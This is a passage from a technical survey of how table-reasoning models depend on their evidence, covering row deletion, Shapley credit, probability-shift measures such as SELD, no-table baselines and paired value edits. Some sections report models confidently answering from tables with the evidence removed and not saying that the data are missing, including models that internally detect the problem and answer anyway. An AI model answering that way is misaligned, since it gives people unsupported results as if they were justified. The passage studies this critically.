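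The number of subsets to try grows quickly with the number of rows. A table with nine rows has 511 non-empty subsets, including 9 single rows and 36 pairs, and a table with thirteen rows has 8,191. For most claims in InfoTabS, though, it would be enough to try the subsets of the relevant rows. A claim with two relevant rows needs three deletions, one for each row and one for both.

Researchers who want a single number for each row instead of a list of subsets can use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Rows are added to an empty table in random order, and the credit goes to the row that makes the model answer "entailed". For the claim that the album came out after 1977, that is whichever of the two rows comes first. For the length claim, it is whichever comes last. Each row therefore gets one half on average for both claims, whereas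 single deletions would give each row zero for the 1977 claim and one for the length claim. The Shapley value gives credit to rows that single deletions miss, but it doesn't distinguish rows that are alternatives from rows that work only together.

Joint deletion also removes more text, which may disrupt the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence in those rows. A fair comparison needs a control in which the experimenter deletes irrelevant rows of the same total length from the same table.

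### Keeping only the relevant rows

One can also delete every row except the relevant ones and see whether the model can still check the claim. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues built a system in which one RoBERTa-large model, trained on rows that people had marked, picks out the rows that seem relevant, and another labels the claim from those rows alone. The table compares this system's accuracy with that of the model that receives every row.

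| What the claim-checking model received | α1 | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole table | 74.88 | 65.55 | 64.94 |
| Rows picked by the trained model | 77.34 | 71.15 | 68.92 |
| Rows picked by people | 78.83 | 71.61 | 71.55 |

Accuracy rises by 4 to 7 points when people pick the rows, so the relevant rows are enough for the model to do at least as well as before. The irrelevant rows probably lowered its accuracy, although part of the gain may come from the system's improved way of turning rows into sentences.

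This design prevents the model from relying on irrelevant rows, because it never receives them, but it doesn't force the model to use the rows it does receive. A good part of the accuracy could still come from the wording of the claims, as it does for the claim-only model. Keeping a row also tests only whether it is sufficient for the answer. Testing whether it is necessary requires deleting it, because a model may do well with only the Released row and just as well with every row except that one, as the good reader in the earlier example would.

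The step that picks the relevant rows can introduce errors. The trained model does almost as well as an individual person on α1 and α2, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 84.5% and 86.6%, compared with 88.6% and 89.2% for people. On α3, which has longer tables and unfamiliar subjects, it scores only 72.6%, missing 508 relevant rows and adding 1,053 irrelevant ones. Missing a relevant row is more serious than adding an irrelevant one, because the model that labels the claim then works from a table without the necessary evidence and cannot recover it.

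In more recent work, systems name the cells that support an answer. *TraceBack* (2026) breaks a question into smaller ones and finds the parts of the table that support each. On FetaQA, a collection of table questions with answers in full sentences, it finds supporting rows with a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 93.4%. On ToTTo, a dataset for describing tables in words, its precision is 71.2% and its recall is 80.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 41% for RoBERTa-large, because they measure how well *TraceBack* finds the rows that support an answer, while the 41% refers to rows whose deletion changed the model's answer.

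A model can also learn to give cell references but cite the wrong cells. *RSAT* (2026) trained six small models to cite cells along with their reasoning. After fine-tuning on examples, the references were nearly always valid, but the cited cells often failed to support the reasoning, and the average faithfulness score was only 0.224. Further training with a reward for well-supported reasoning raised it to 0.826. This makes the reasoning much easier to check, but the model may still have reached the answer in some other way and then found cells to go with it. An experimenter could test for this by deleting the cited cells and seeing whether the answer changes.

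### Measuring shifts in the model's probabilities

A model's label or answer is only the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose a model with the full table gives the length claim a 92% probability of being entailed and a 5% probability of being neutral. Without the Length row, these become 60% and 35%. The label is "entailed" both times, so a test that compares only labels would show no effect from deleting the row.

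Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, studied this problem in ordinary text. They looked at context compression, where a program shortens a model's input to save computing time and may drop the sentences the answer depends on. They call it silent evidence loss when the evidence is removed but the answer stays the same. Their questions come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining facts from several passages.

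For each question, they deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer and, separately, an unmarked sentence of exactly the same length from the same paragraph. In their development data, neither deletion changed the answer in 63% to 78% of cases. They then took such cases from a new set of 2,414 questions and checked whether various measures could be used to identify which deletion had removed the evidence. A measure passes on a case if it shows a larger change for the supporting sentence, so chance is 50%.

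| Measure | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of the original answer | 53.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two sets of probabilities | 70.3 |
| SELD | 82.7 |

SELD compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary at the point where the answer begins, with and without the deleted text. It takes the logarithms of both sets of probabilities and computes one minus their correlation. The model would almost never produce most of these tokens, but their probabilities still reflect the deletion. When Lei and Liu left out the 1,000 most likely tokens, the result hardly changed, at 82.4%. The deletion had affected the model even though the effect barely showed in its answer.

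Memory explains few of the unchanged answers. In 751 cases, the deleted sentence contained the only mention of the answer or of a linking fact, and the model still gave the same answer. Given the same questions without any text, the models answered correctly in only 87 of these cases.

The remaining text probably supported some of the unchanged answers. Lei and Liu warn that the annotated sentences support an answer but may not be necessary for it. Consistent with this, answers stayed the same less often when more of the evidence was missing. In another test, the researchers started from compressed texts and removed every remaining word of the supporting sentences. The answer stayed the same throughout for only 26% to 37% of questions, depending on the model. This criterion is stricter because the answer also had to stay the same after compression. On MuSiQue, a third collection, the models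 repeated about one in five of their correct answers when given a version of the text labelled as insufficient to answer the question.

The same reasoning applies to tables, but the rates will probably differ. An article often repeats a fact, while the rows of an infobox overlap less, so an answer should stay the same less often when a single row is deleted. But claim checking has only three labels, so a model that has lost its evidence is more likely to guess its original answer. The models Lei and Liu tested, which were open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, are also small by current standards and quite different from a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

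Lei and Liu's results are a reason not to rely on the probability of the original label, which is the simplest probability to track in a table test. In their tests on text, the corresponding measure did barely better than chance when the answer stayed the same. A model fine-tuned for claim checking has only three labels, so a change can't show up in the probabilities of many unlikely words. However, Lei and Liu found that comparing a model's final internal state before and after the deletion worked about as well as SELD, at 82.5%. The same comparison could be made with RoBERTa-large, using the deletion of an equally long irrelevant row as the control.

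Such a test would show more reliably whether a relevant row affects the model at all, but it would still make mistakes, since SELD picked the wrong deletion in about one case in six. SELD also ranks two deletions from the same text without giving a threshold above which a row counts as used. If two rows carry the same information, deleting one may barely change even the internal state, so the experimenter would still have to delete both together.

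## Removing the relevant cells or the whole table in question answering

When the evidence is removed from a table, a claim-checking model can still choose a correct label, neutral. A question-answering model should usually say that the table doesn't contain the answer. If the model gives the original answer anyway, it must have remembered it, guessed it or worked it out from the remaining cells.

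A right answer after a removal is more informative in question answering than in claim checking, because free answers are hard to guess. *Efficient Table Retrieval and Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Table-LLaVA 7B, a model that reads images of tables, scores 9.57 on WikiTableQuestions and 56.37 on TabFact, where chance is about 50, when given a table picked at random. Its TabFact score is only slightly higher, at 57.27, when a search program picks the table for the claim.

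A wrong answer after a removal is harder to interpret. *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (Bhandari, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses a table of one athlete's competitions and the question "What was the first venue for the Asian Games?" The answer, "Bangkok, Thailand", is in the row for 1998, and the researchers remove it. A careful reader would then reply that the venue is missing, while a careless one might say Busan, the venue in the row for the 2002 Asian Games. Exact match counts both replies as wrong, so a low score after a removal doesn't show that the model noticed anything missing.

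### The questions and systems in FREB-TQA

Zhou and colleagues built the FREB-TQA benchmark from the development sets of WikiTableQuestions, TAT-QA and two more collections based on Wikipedia tables, WikiSQL and SQA. The table shows how many lookup questions (one cell) and reasoning questions (several cells) came from each.

| Source | Lookup questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 205 | 1,562 |
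| WikiSQL | 6,013 | 0 |
| SQA | 157 | 0 |
| TAT-QA | 114 | 539 |

The removal tests use only the reasoning questions. In WikiTableQuestions, the researchers selected questions whose answer appears in no cell of the table or that contain a comparative or superlative such as "least". In a hand-checked sample, 83% of the selected questions needed reasoning, so about one in six may not.

Of the six systems, TAPEX and OmniTab are fine-tuned to read a question and a table and write the answer directly. TaPas and Binder work in steps. TaPas selects cells and an operation such as counting, and Binder has GPT-3.5 write a query, which a program then runs on the table. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 2 for the task but only prompted GPT-3.5.

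In one test, Zhou and colleagues removed all the cells marked as relevant to the question. In another, they replaced the whole table with a single cell containing "None". The table below gives exact match (in %) on WikiTableQuestions.

| System | Original table | Without the relevant cells | Without the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 52.26 | 9.57 | 8.84 |
| OmniTab | 58.12 | 12.55 | 7.76 |
| TaPas | 47.02 | 8.21 | 2.80 |
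| Binder | 45.67 | 11.62 | 6.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.06 | 16.52 | 6.95 |
| LLaMA 2 | 35.92 | 11.91 | 7.44 |

GPT-3.5 lost 25.5 points when Zhou and colleagues removed the relevant cells, so at least 61% of its right answers depended on those cells. For the other systems, the minimum is between 67% and 83%. These results are much better than RoBERTa-large's in claim checking, where deleting a relevant row made no difference for about half the pairs. But the comparison favors the question-answering systems, because they lost all the relevant cells at once and can seldom guess a free-form answer without them.

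Zhou and colleagues conclude that TaPas pays the most attention to the cell values, since it scores lowest after both removals. Its low scores could also be due to its design. TaPas can only return cells or the result of an operation on them, so it cannot output a remembered name that isn't in the table. When the table is one cell containing "None", almost the only correct answers it can give are small counts such as 1. A low no-table score for this kind of system is therefore little evidence of how much it uses the table's contents.

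### What the remaining cells contribute

GPT-3.5 scores 9.6 points higher with only the relevant cells removed than with the whole table removed, so the remaining cells must help it. They may contain the same information in another form. For example, if a table lists a team's results by year and one year cell is blank, a reader can work out the year from the rows above and below. The remaining cells can also narrow down a guess. If the vote counts are removed from an election table but the names stay, a random guess among five candidates is right a fifth of the time. Row position, the cue described earlier, also remains after the removal. The remaining cells may also help the model recognise a Wikipedia table from its training text.

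Some questions may still have been answerable after the removal. A language model had marked the relevant cells in WikiTableQuestions. Zhou and colleagues asked three people to judge, for 100 questions, whether removing the marked cells prevented a reader from answering. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-3.5's 16.52% probably includes some correct answers to questions that could still be answered from the edited table.

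The prompt also encouraged guessing. It instructed GPT-3.5 to return only the answer, did not include an option to decline, and gave three worked examples, all answerable.

On TAT-QA, GPT-3.5 fell from 36.17% to 1.73% without the relevant cells and to zero without the table. The fine-tuned systems, TAPEX and OmniTab, started with much lower scores but lost a smaller share of them. TAPEX's percentages correspond to 52 right answers out of 539 with the original tables, 29 without the relevant cells and 19 without the table. OmniTab's correspond to 54, 33 and 21. All the answers they still got right after the removals were "2019", which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a bias learned in fine-tuning. More than half of the two systems' right answers on the original tables could therefore have been guesses of "2019". That guess probably works better when the column headings are still there, because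 a question about which year had the higher figure may have only two or three years to choose from.

### The tests of Bhandari and colleagues

Bhandari and colleagues tested twelve open models released between July 2023 and April 2024, half with fewer than 10 billion parameters and half with more than 40 billion. In a 2025 revision of their paper, they report average exact match on WikiTableQuestions, TAT-QA and SciTab, a collection of claims about tables in scientific papers. They removed the whole table and, in a separate test on WikiTableQuestions, only the correct answer. They also replaced the answer with another value, a test covered later with other tables that contradict known facts.

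| Exact match (%) | WikiTableQuestions, larger / smaller models | TAT-QA, larger / smaller | SciTab, larger / smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 36 / 25 | 33 / 20 | 9.8 / 13.2 |
| Answer removed | 7 / 3 | not tested | not tested |
| No table | 6 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The paper's wording doesn't always fit these numbers. The text gives the share of questions that the models answer without a table as about 5%, but the figures are 6% for the larger models and 2% for the smaller ones. The conclusion states that models perform well on WikiTableQuestions without tables, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

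Bhandari and colleagues also write that removing the answer hurts performance less than removing the whole table, and infer that the table's structure helps even when the relevant data are gone. The difference is one percentage point, which on 141 questions is between one and two questions and too little to support the inference. The two tests also used different sets of questions, 204 for the missing table and 141 for the missing answer, because an answer can only be removed from a table that contains it.

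The gap for GPT-3.5 in FREB-TQA was much larger, probably because of the kind of question. A model can't pick out an answer cell that has been removed, but FREB-TQA questions often ask for a count or a comparison, which a model can still guess from the remaining cells.

Bhandari and colleagues suggest that familiarity with Wikipedia may inflate scores on WikiTableQuestions, because the models score almost nothing without a table on the other two collections. Memory is a plausible reason for the difference from TAT-QA, but exact financial figures are also harder to guess than small counts or country names. The zero on SciTab needs another explanation, because SciTab is a classification task and a model that named a label at random should often be right. Even with the table, scores of 10% to 13% are suspiciously low, most likely because the models didn't give their answers in the form that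 exact match requires.

### No-table scores for newer models

More recent scores without the table range from near zero to well over half, depending on the material. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, wrote 209 questions about database tables. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from 2025, reached an F1 score of 0.755 with the right table and 0.014 without one. In a similar check reported in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B used only its own knowledge to judge claims about large tables of figures and got 0.4% of them right.

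Tian and colleagues also gave the model whichever table a search program ranked first. The best program found the right table for 18.2% of the questions. For about half of the questions, it chose a near-copy that the researchers had altered to remove the answer. The model's score was 0.139. The questions with the right table would account for about 0.137 of that (0.182 × 0.755), so the near-copies and other wrong tables added almost nothing. Unlike GPT-3.5 on WikiTableQuestions, this model hardly ever answered correctly from a table without the relevant information.

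Answer format and training can considerably raise a model's score without the table. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in mobile-network standards. Without the tables, general-purpose open models scored between 17% and 40.6%, while the best ones scored over 90% with them. Some of the score without the tables must come from guessing among the options. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on documents from the field, including some of the tables but none of the questions. Its score without the tables rose from 26% to 58%.

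For the strongest commercial models, the closest evidence comes from questions about text. *LastingBench* (2025) found that the best models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored up to 0.41 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on 2WikiMQA without the passages. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini and Claude answered 31% to 78% of the questions in existing benchmarks without a passage. When the researchers replaced the questions with new ones designed to rule out memory, GPT-5 scored 1.4% on the HotpotQA version. Many of these benchmarks draw on Wikipedia, as WikiTableQuestions does, so the 6% or 7% for the models of 2023 and 2024 probably understates what current models know about its tables.

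### Whether models decline to answer

Researchers have to score refusals separately from right answers to find out whether a model detected the removal. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) uses tables with missing values and scores accuracy separately from acknowledging that data are absent. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a reply as declining to answer if it expresses uncertainty or ignorance, or points out a problem with the question, and uses a language model to judge each reply.

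The most detailed results on recent models come from Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*. They edited spreadsheets and data files until questions about them had no supported answer. Five of the seven kinds of edit remove something, such as a column, the values in it, a whole file or the headings needed to interpret the numbers. The other two introduce conflicting values or headings. Ten experts checked the edited items and passed about 86% of them. The models could run code to inspect the files.

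A full refusal is a response that identifies what is missing and gives no result. A partial refusal is one that mentions the problem but offers a speculative or substitute answer. The table gives the percentage of responses of each type, averaged over the benchmark's two source collections.

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No valid refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 15 | 68 |
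| Qwen3.7-Max | 11 | 7 | 82 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 9 | 9 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 8 | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5 | 8 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 3 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5 | 5 | 91 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 4 | 5 | 92 |

These averages somewhat understate how well models respond to removals, because they also include conflicts. With one point for a full refusal and half a point for a partial one, the models averaged 16.49% on removals and 0.46% on conflicts. The overall average implies that about 70% of the edits were removals, so GPT-5.5, which scored 24.21% overall, must have scored about 34% on removals. Even the best model therefore failed most of the time, although a missing column or file should be fairly easy to notice.

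Of the failed responses that Shi and colleagues inspected, 74.8% gave an unsupported answer without mentioning any problem. They think a model that has found a way to compute a result tends to continue without checking whether the data still justify it. Code makes this easy, because a program that averages a column often skips empty cells and returns a number without an error. Warning the models in the prompt about such edits raised the scores, but they remained low.

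A model may detect that something is missing and still answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are worse at declining to answer, even though they can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Similarly, Lei and Liu found that a deletion from ordinary text changed the model's internal state but not its answer.

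A model's willingness to answer also affects its score on the simpler removal tests. *Sufficient Context* (2024) tested models on passages that didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Claude declined more often than Gemini and GPT and gave fewer correct answers. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore have different no-table scores if one guesses more readily.

### What a no-table score can bound

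The no-table score gives a reasonable estimate, but not a strict limit, of the most that memory can contribute when the table is present. GPT-3.5 can answer only 7% of the questions without a table, so by this estimate memory explains at most 7 of its 42 points. Memory could contribute more, because a model may have memorized an answer but not give it without a table, or produce it only when the other cells are present.

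Many questions also have a different answer, or none, when the table is missing. The first Asian Games took place in New Delhi in 1951, so a model that answers the earlier question from general knowledge will output New Delhi, which exact match will count as wrong. The expected answer is Bangkok only because the table covers one athlete's career. Another question, used as an example in the GPT-3.5 prompt, is about the number of games in which the winning team scored more than four points, but it doesn't specify which games. Even a model that had memorised the table could not identify it from this question. Ezzakri and colleagues avoid this problem by naming the table and the document in the prompt.

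The no-table score isn't a lower limit on how much a model relies on memory when it has the table either, since a model that remembers a fact can still look it up. The fine-tuned model in TeleTables scored 58% without the tables and 65% with them, which is consistent with two explanations. It may have relied on memory in both tests and gained little from the tables, or it may have read the tables whenever it had them and answered mostly the same questions correctly.

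To tell whether a model is using the table or its memory, an experimenter has to give it a table that disagrees with what it remembers. Also testing the model without a table is still useful, because it shows which of the original facts the model knew. Wang and Liu, who built a football database with altered facts, plan to add this baseline to separate errors caused by memory from ordinary reasoning mistakes.

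## Inserting rows and changing values

Deleting part of a table tests what a model does with less information. Inserting a row or changing a value gives the model new information, which should change some answers but not others.

### Insertions and updates on InfoTabS

Gupta and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large with three kinds of edit. They inserted a row with a new key, replaced one item in a row that lists several, or updated a whole row by deleting it and inserting another.

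The table gives the invalid-change rates, averaged over the three test sets (in %).

| Label before the edit | Row inserted | One item changed | One row deleted, another inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 3.44 | 0.14 | 4.57 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Contradicted | 6.55 | 0.33 | 8.13 |

The two zeros tell us nothing about the model, since the scoring rules allow any move away from neutral after an insertion.

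A model that read the table correctly would also change no predictions for the other two labels after an insertion, but about one in fifteen contradicted predictions changed. An inserted row, such as a list of singles, is seldom relevant to the claim, so these changes resemble the roughly 6% that followed the deletion of an irrelevant row.

Deletions and insertions tend to cause different errors. When Gupta and colleagues deleted a random row, entailed predictions went wrong more often than contradicted ones (6.0% against 3.3%). When they inserted a row, with or without a deletion, contradicted predictions went wrong nearly twice as often as entailed ones. Both patterns hold on all three test sets. This may be because the model's prediction depends partly on how many of the claim's words match something in the table. Deleting a row removes possible matches, which makes "contradicted" more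 likely, and inserting a row has the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it would be easy to do. For the release claim, an experimenter could insert a row about a tour that finished at the end of 1979, which shares several words with the claim but has no bearing on when the album came out.

### What kind of row the experimenter adds

How a model should respond to an added row depends on the row and the question. In the vote table from the earlier example, Olsson has 4 votes and Leslie has 15. If we treat the table as a complete list, four possible additions have the following effects.

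| Added row | How many votes did Olsson receive? | Who received the fewest votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Berg, 400 votes | 4 | Olsson |
| Berg, 2 votes | 4 | Berg |
| Olson, 40 votes | 4 | Olsson |
| Olsson, 40 votes | unclear | unclear |

Berg's 2 votes don't affect the answer to one question but determine the answer to the other, so whether a row is relevant depends on the question. The near-duplicate row for Olson doesn't change either answer, but a model that matches names loosely may read the wrong number. The second row for Olsson conflicts with the existing one, and a good reader would point this out instead of choosing between 4 and 40.

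*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) adds both irrelevant rows and near-duplicates. In one example, a table lists donations by five people, and the question concerns two of them, Eve and Eli. A program adds rows with random names and plausible amounts, then shuffles the table. A language model then inserts people with similar names, such as Elliot, next to Eve and Eli, and adds four columns that fit the subject but don't contain the answer. The final table has 308 rows and seven columns, but answering the question still takes only two lookups.

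Shi and colleagues apply the same idea to columns, for example by adding operating profit to a table that already has net profit. Their rules require that the question and the original table clearly rule out the new column. Using the new column must also give a wrong answer, since otherwise a model's mistake in choosing it would go undetected.

Models seem to have the most trouble with conflicting information. In the refusal tests described earlier, they almost never declined to answer because of a conflict. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* also finds that performance falls when the same entity appears more than once in a table.

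### Separating distraction from length

Adding rows makes a table both longer and more distracting, and either change could cause a wrong answer. In *CABINET*, Patnaik, Changwal and colleagues (2024) inserted rows from other tables at random positions in the WikiTableQuestions tables. The other tables only needed to have the same number of columns. Tables with up to 150 cells got one extra row, and those with more than 450 cells got eight.

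OmniTab lost about 19% of its accuracy, which implies a fall from about 63% to 51%. CABINET, the researchers' own system, lost about 11.5%, or roughly from 69% to 61%. CABINET rates each piece of the table for relevance to the question and gives less relevant pieces less weight before a model built on OmniTab reads them.

Length can hardly explain OmniTab's loss of 12 points. A table with 21 rows and six columns, about average for the reasoning questions in FREB-TQA, would have become only 5% longer. Distraction may not explain all of the loss either. One question in the dataset asks which college has the top enrollment. If a row inserted from another table has a larger number in that column, a model that takes the table literally will give a different answer. Patnaik and colleagues don't mention working out new answers for the edited tables, so they may have marked some reasonable responses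 as wrong.

More recent tests use much larger tables. In *When TableQA Meets Noise*, Ye, Guo and colleagues (2025) built one set of questions about naturally large tables and another about tables with added noise. For the noisy set, they had a language model add rows and columns to the shorter tables. They then changed 15% of the cells that did not contain the answer, replacing words with near-synonyms and numbers with values outside the range of the answer. They checked by hand that the original answer to every question was still correct. The table shows accuracy (in %) for two ways of using GPT-4o and for EnoTab, their own system, which removes irrelevant parts of the table before GPT-4o answers.

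| Method | Noisy tables, about 28,700 tokens | Naturally large tables, about 9,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62.8 | 66.4 |
| Writing an SQL query | 61.7 | 46.3 |
| EnoTab | 80.3 | 75.3 |

The two sets differ in length, noise and questions, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of any one factor. The noisy tables are nearly three times as long, yet GPT-4o's direct answers are only 3.6 points worse on them. Queries do 15 points better on the noisy tables. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the more complex structures and data formats of the naturally large tables, which would make it harder to write a working query. A few cells in an unexpected format affect a query more than a thousand extra rows in a regular format.

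An experimenter has to vary length or distraction while holding the other fixed to separate their effects. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) does this for text passages by changing the proportion of hard distractors while keeping the total length the same. The remaining passages are easier distractors. The table gives some of its results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on the Natural Questions collection.

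| Hard distractors | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
| 1% | 75.0 | 43.5 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 70.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 |
| 80% | 60.0 | 22.0 | 24.0 |

Going from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens without hard distractors lowers the score by about 20 points. At 128,000 tokens, making 1% of the material hard distractors lowers it by another 20, and increasing that share to 80% lowers it by only 11 more. If tables behave similarly, a few near-duplicate rows could lower scores as much as a very large number of unrelated ones. The effect may differ in larger models, and also in tables, because a row is much shorter than a passage.

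Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of table length. When they gave models only the cells needed for the calculation or comparison, GPT-3.5's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions rose from 38.9% to 51.7%. They conclude that such models do much better when the table is short. But shortening a table this way also removes all the distracting rows and columns, and because people chose which cells to keep, the models didn't have to find the relevant ones themselves.

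Comparing naturally small and large tables has a similar weakness. In *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (2025), Code Llama 70B writes SQL queries and answers 41.6% of questions correctly on small tables and 29.8% on large ones. A query works the same way on ten rows as on a thousand, so the difference probably comes from other features of the large tables or from harder questions about them.

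A better test would use three versions of each table: the original, one with many clearly irrelevant rows added, and one of that same longer length in which some of the added rows are near-duplicates. Comparing the first two would show the effect of length, and comparing the last two would show the effect of distraction. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) controls for size in a similar way, using versions of the same table of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens while keeping the question and the kind of edit fixed.

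### The low rates for updates

After Gupta and colleagues changed a single item in a row, at most 0.33% of predictions changed in an invalid way. They count this as a positive result, since the model mostly keeps its predictions. But they note that the model may not register such a small change, and a model that ignores the table would have 0% invalid changes.

A rough estimate suggests that this test can barely distinguish a model that reads the updates from one that misses them. The deletion results suggested that about one row in eight is relevant to a claim. If so, and if the updated row lists three items of which the claim mentions one, only about 4% of the updates affect the evidence. A model that read the table perfectly would therefore keep its label about 96% of the time, and a model that missed every update would keep it 100% of the time. The scoring rule hides most of this difference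 because it counts a failure to change the label as valid.

Edits that should change the label are more revealing. When annotators altered tables to reverse the correct labels, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 72% to 44%. The model therefore missed many changes that affected the label, although having memorized the original facts may have contributed to its errors.

### Paired edits in FREB-TQA

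Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by making two edits for each question, one that changes the answer and one that doesn't. Three annotators cut the tables down to the cells needed for the answer, to reduce the effect of length, then changed one or two values for each edit. Raising Olsson's count to 361, as in the earlier example, changes the answer. Olsson remains the answer if Leslie's count is changed from 15 to 1,500 instead. Half of the changed values for WikiTableQuestions are numbers and half are words.

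The table below gives exact match on the shortened tables before the edit, followed by the variation percentages for the two edits. The last column is a minimum calculated from the other columns, as explained below. All figures are percentages.

| System | Right before the edit | Variation, answer changes | Variation, answer stays | Right answers that stayed right when the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
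| TAPEX | 48.03 | 30.00 | 5.65 | at least 38 |
| OmniTab | 54.69 | 26.46 | 4.76 | at least 52 |
| TaPas | 48.57 | 16.39 | 3.81 | at least 66 |
| Binder | 50.88 | 14.56 | 7.96 | at least 71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.70 | 23.20 | 8.78 | at least 55 |
| LLaMA 2 | 33.88 | 32.45 | 6.31 | at least 4 |

TAPEX shows why both edits are necessary. It is more stable than GPT-3.5 when the answer should stay the same (5.65% against 8.78%), but does worse when the answer should change (30.00% against 23.20%). TAPEX may therefore be stable on the first kind of edit partly because it fails to respond to the values.

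A system that always repeated its original answer would get every previously right answer wrong once the correct answer changed. Its variation percentage would be at least as high as its accuracy before the edit, which is 48% for TAPEX. TAPEX's variation percentage is only 30%, so it was right both before and after the edit on at least 18% of the questions, or 38% of those it originally got right. It can't have just repeated an answer from memory on these questions.

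The figures are consistent with LLaMA 2 almost never following the change, but they don't prove it, because the variation percentage also includes answers that went from wrong to right. If there were many of these, the model lost fewer right answers and the true share in the last column is higher.

The measure can also make a weak system look stable. On the financial tables of TAT-QA, TAPEX has a variation percentage of only 8.38% when the answer changes, compared with 26.82% for GPT-3.5. But TAPEX originally got only about 10% of those questions right, against 46% for GPT-3.5, so it had few right answers to lose.

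### Systems that run a query

The two systems that carry out an operation on the table, TaPas and Binder, have the lowest variation on WikiTableQuestions when the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the cell values entering directly into the final step. Suppose Binder translates the question about votes into a query for the name with the smallest value in the votes column. The same query returns Olsson from the original table and Leslie from the edited one, so the model only has to write the query correctly, whereas GPT-3.5 has to compare the new numbers itself.

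Comparing Binder with GPT-3.5 is especially useful because Binder uses GPT-3.5 to write its queries. Both get about 51% right on the shortened tables from WikiTableQuestions, but when the answer changes, the variation is 14.56% for Binder and 23.20% for GPT-3.5. On TAT-QA, the difference is larger, with 9.50% for Binder and 26.82% for GPT-3.5. Binder's variation there is almost as high when the answer stays the same (8.19%), so its remaining errors probably have little to do with whether the answer changes. They may occur because Binder writes a different query for the edited table, or one that doesn't run.

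A query can also contain a shortcut. A query that selects the last row gives the right answer as long as the table is sorted by votes, and one that looks for a candidate with exactly 4 votes works only on the original table. An experimenter can detect both shortcuts by saving the query and running it on the edited table without asking the model again. If the saved query gives the right new answer, any mistake the system makes on the edited table must come from writing a different query.

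In an error analysis on WikiTableQuestions, Ye and colleagues found that queries failed most often because they referred to something that didn't exist, such as a missing column. Syntax errors were the next most common cause. Some cells also hold several values, such as "1–1" for one win and one loss, and a simple query can't separate them.

### When a wrong answer is a calculation error

A model may use a changed value and still get the answer wrong. If Olsson's count changes from 4 to 361, the correct answer to a question about the total number of votes rises from 19 to 376. A model that still answers 19 has probably not used the new value, while one that answers 366 has probably used it but added incorrectly. Exact match and variation percentage do not distinguish between these errors.

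When the question compares two candidates, the wrong answer alone can't distinguish between a model that missed Olsson's new count and one that compared 361 with 15 incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model able to compare 15 and 4 may struggle with a much larger number that it has rarely seen in such tables. Asking separately how many votes Olsson received is one way to check. If the model answers 361 but still names Olsson as the candidate with the fewest votes, it can read the value but compares it incorrectly.

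*Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* gives an idea of how much arithmetic can matter, though most of its edits change the claim, not the table. For example, one claim about a film with a budget of $137 million and box office of $245.4 million correctly gives the profit as $108.4 million, and an altered version gives $120.9 million. On claims involving arithmetic, the accuracy of PaLM 2, a language model from Google, fell by about two-thirds after the edits. The model may have been unable to do the calculations or may have judged the claims by their wording.

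One test in the same study edits the tables, using 1,000 claims that contain numbers. Each edit swapped two or more cells and reversed the claim's correct label, which was either entailed or contradicted. Accuracy rose after the edits in 10 of the 13 combinations of model and prompting method. For NT5, a model trained for numerical tasks, the reported increase is 159%.

That increase must be relative to the original accuracy, because accuracy cannot rise by 159 percentage points. NT5 must therefore have started below 39%, worse than guessing between the two labels. The researchers suggest that some models exploit patterns in the dataset and favour one label. If most of the original claims have the same label, a model that favours the other one will do badly at first and improve when the labels reverse, without reading the new values. A rise in accuracy after an edit is therefore no better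 evidence of careful reading than a fall. The researchers also acknowledge that this test covers only one dataset and one way of editing the tables.

### Models that write code

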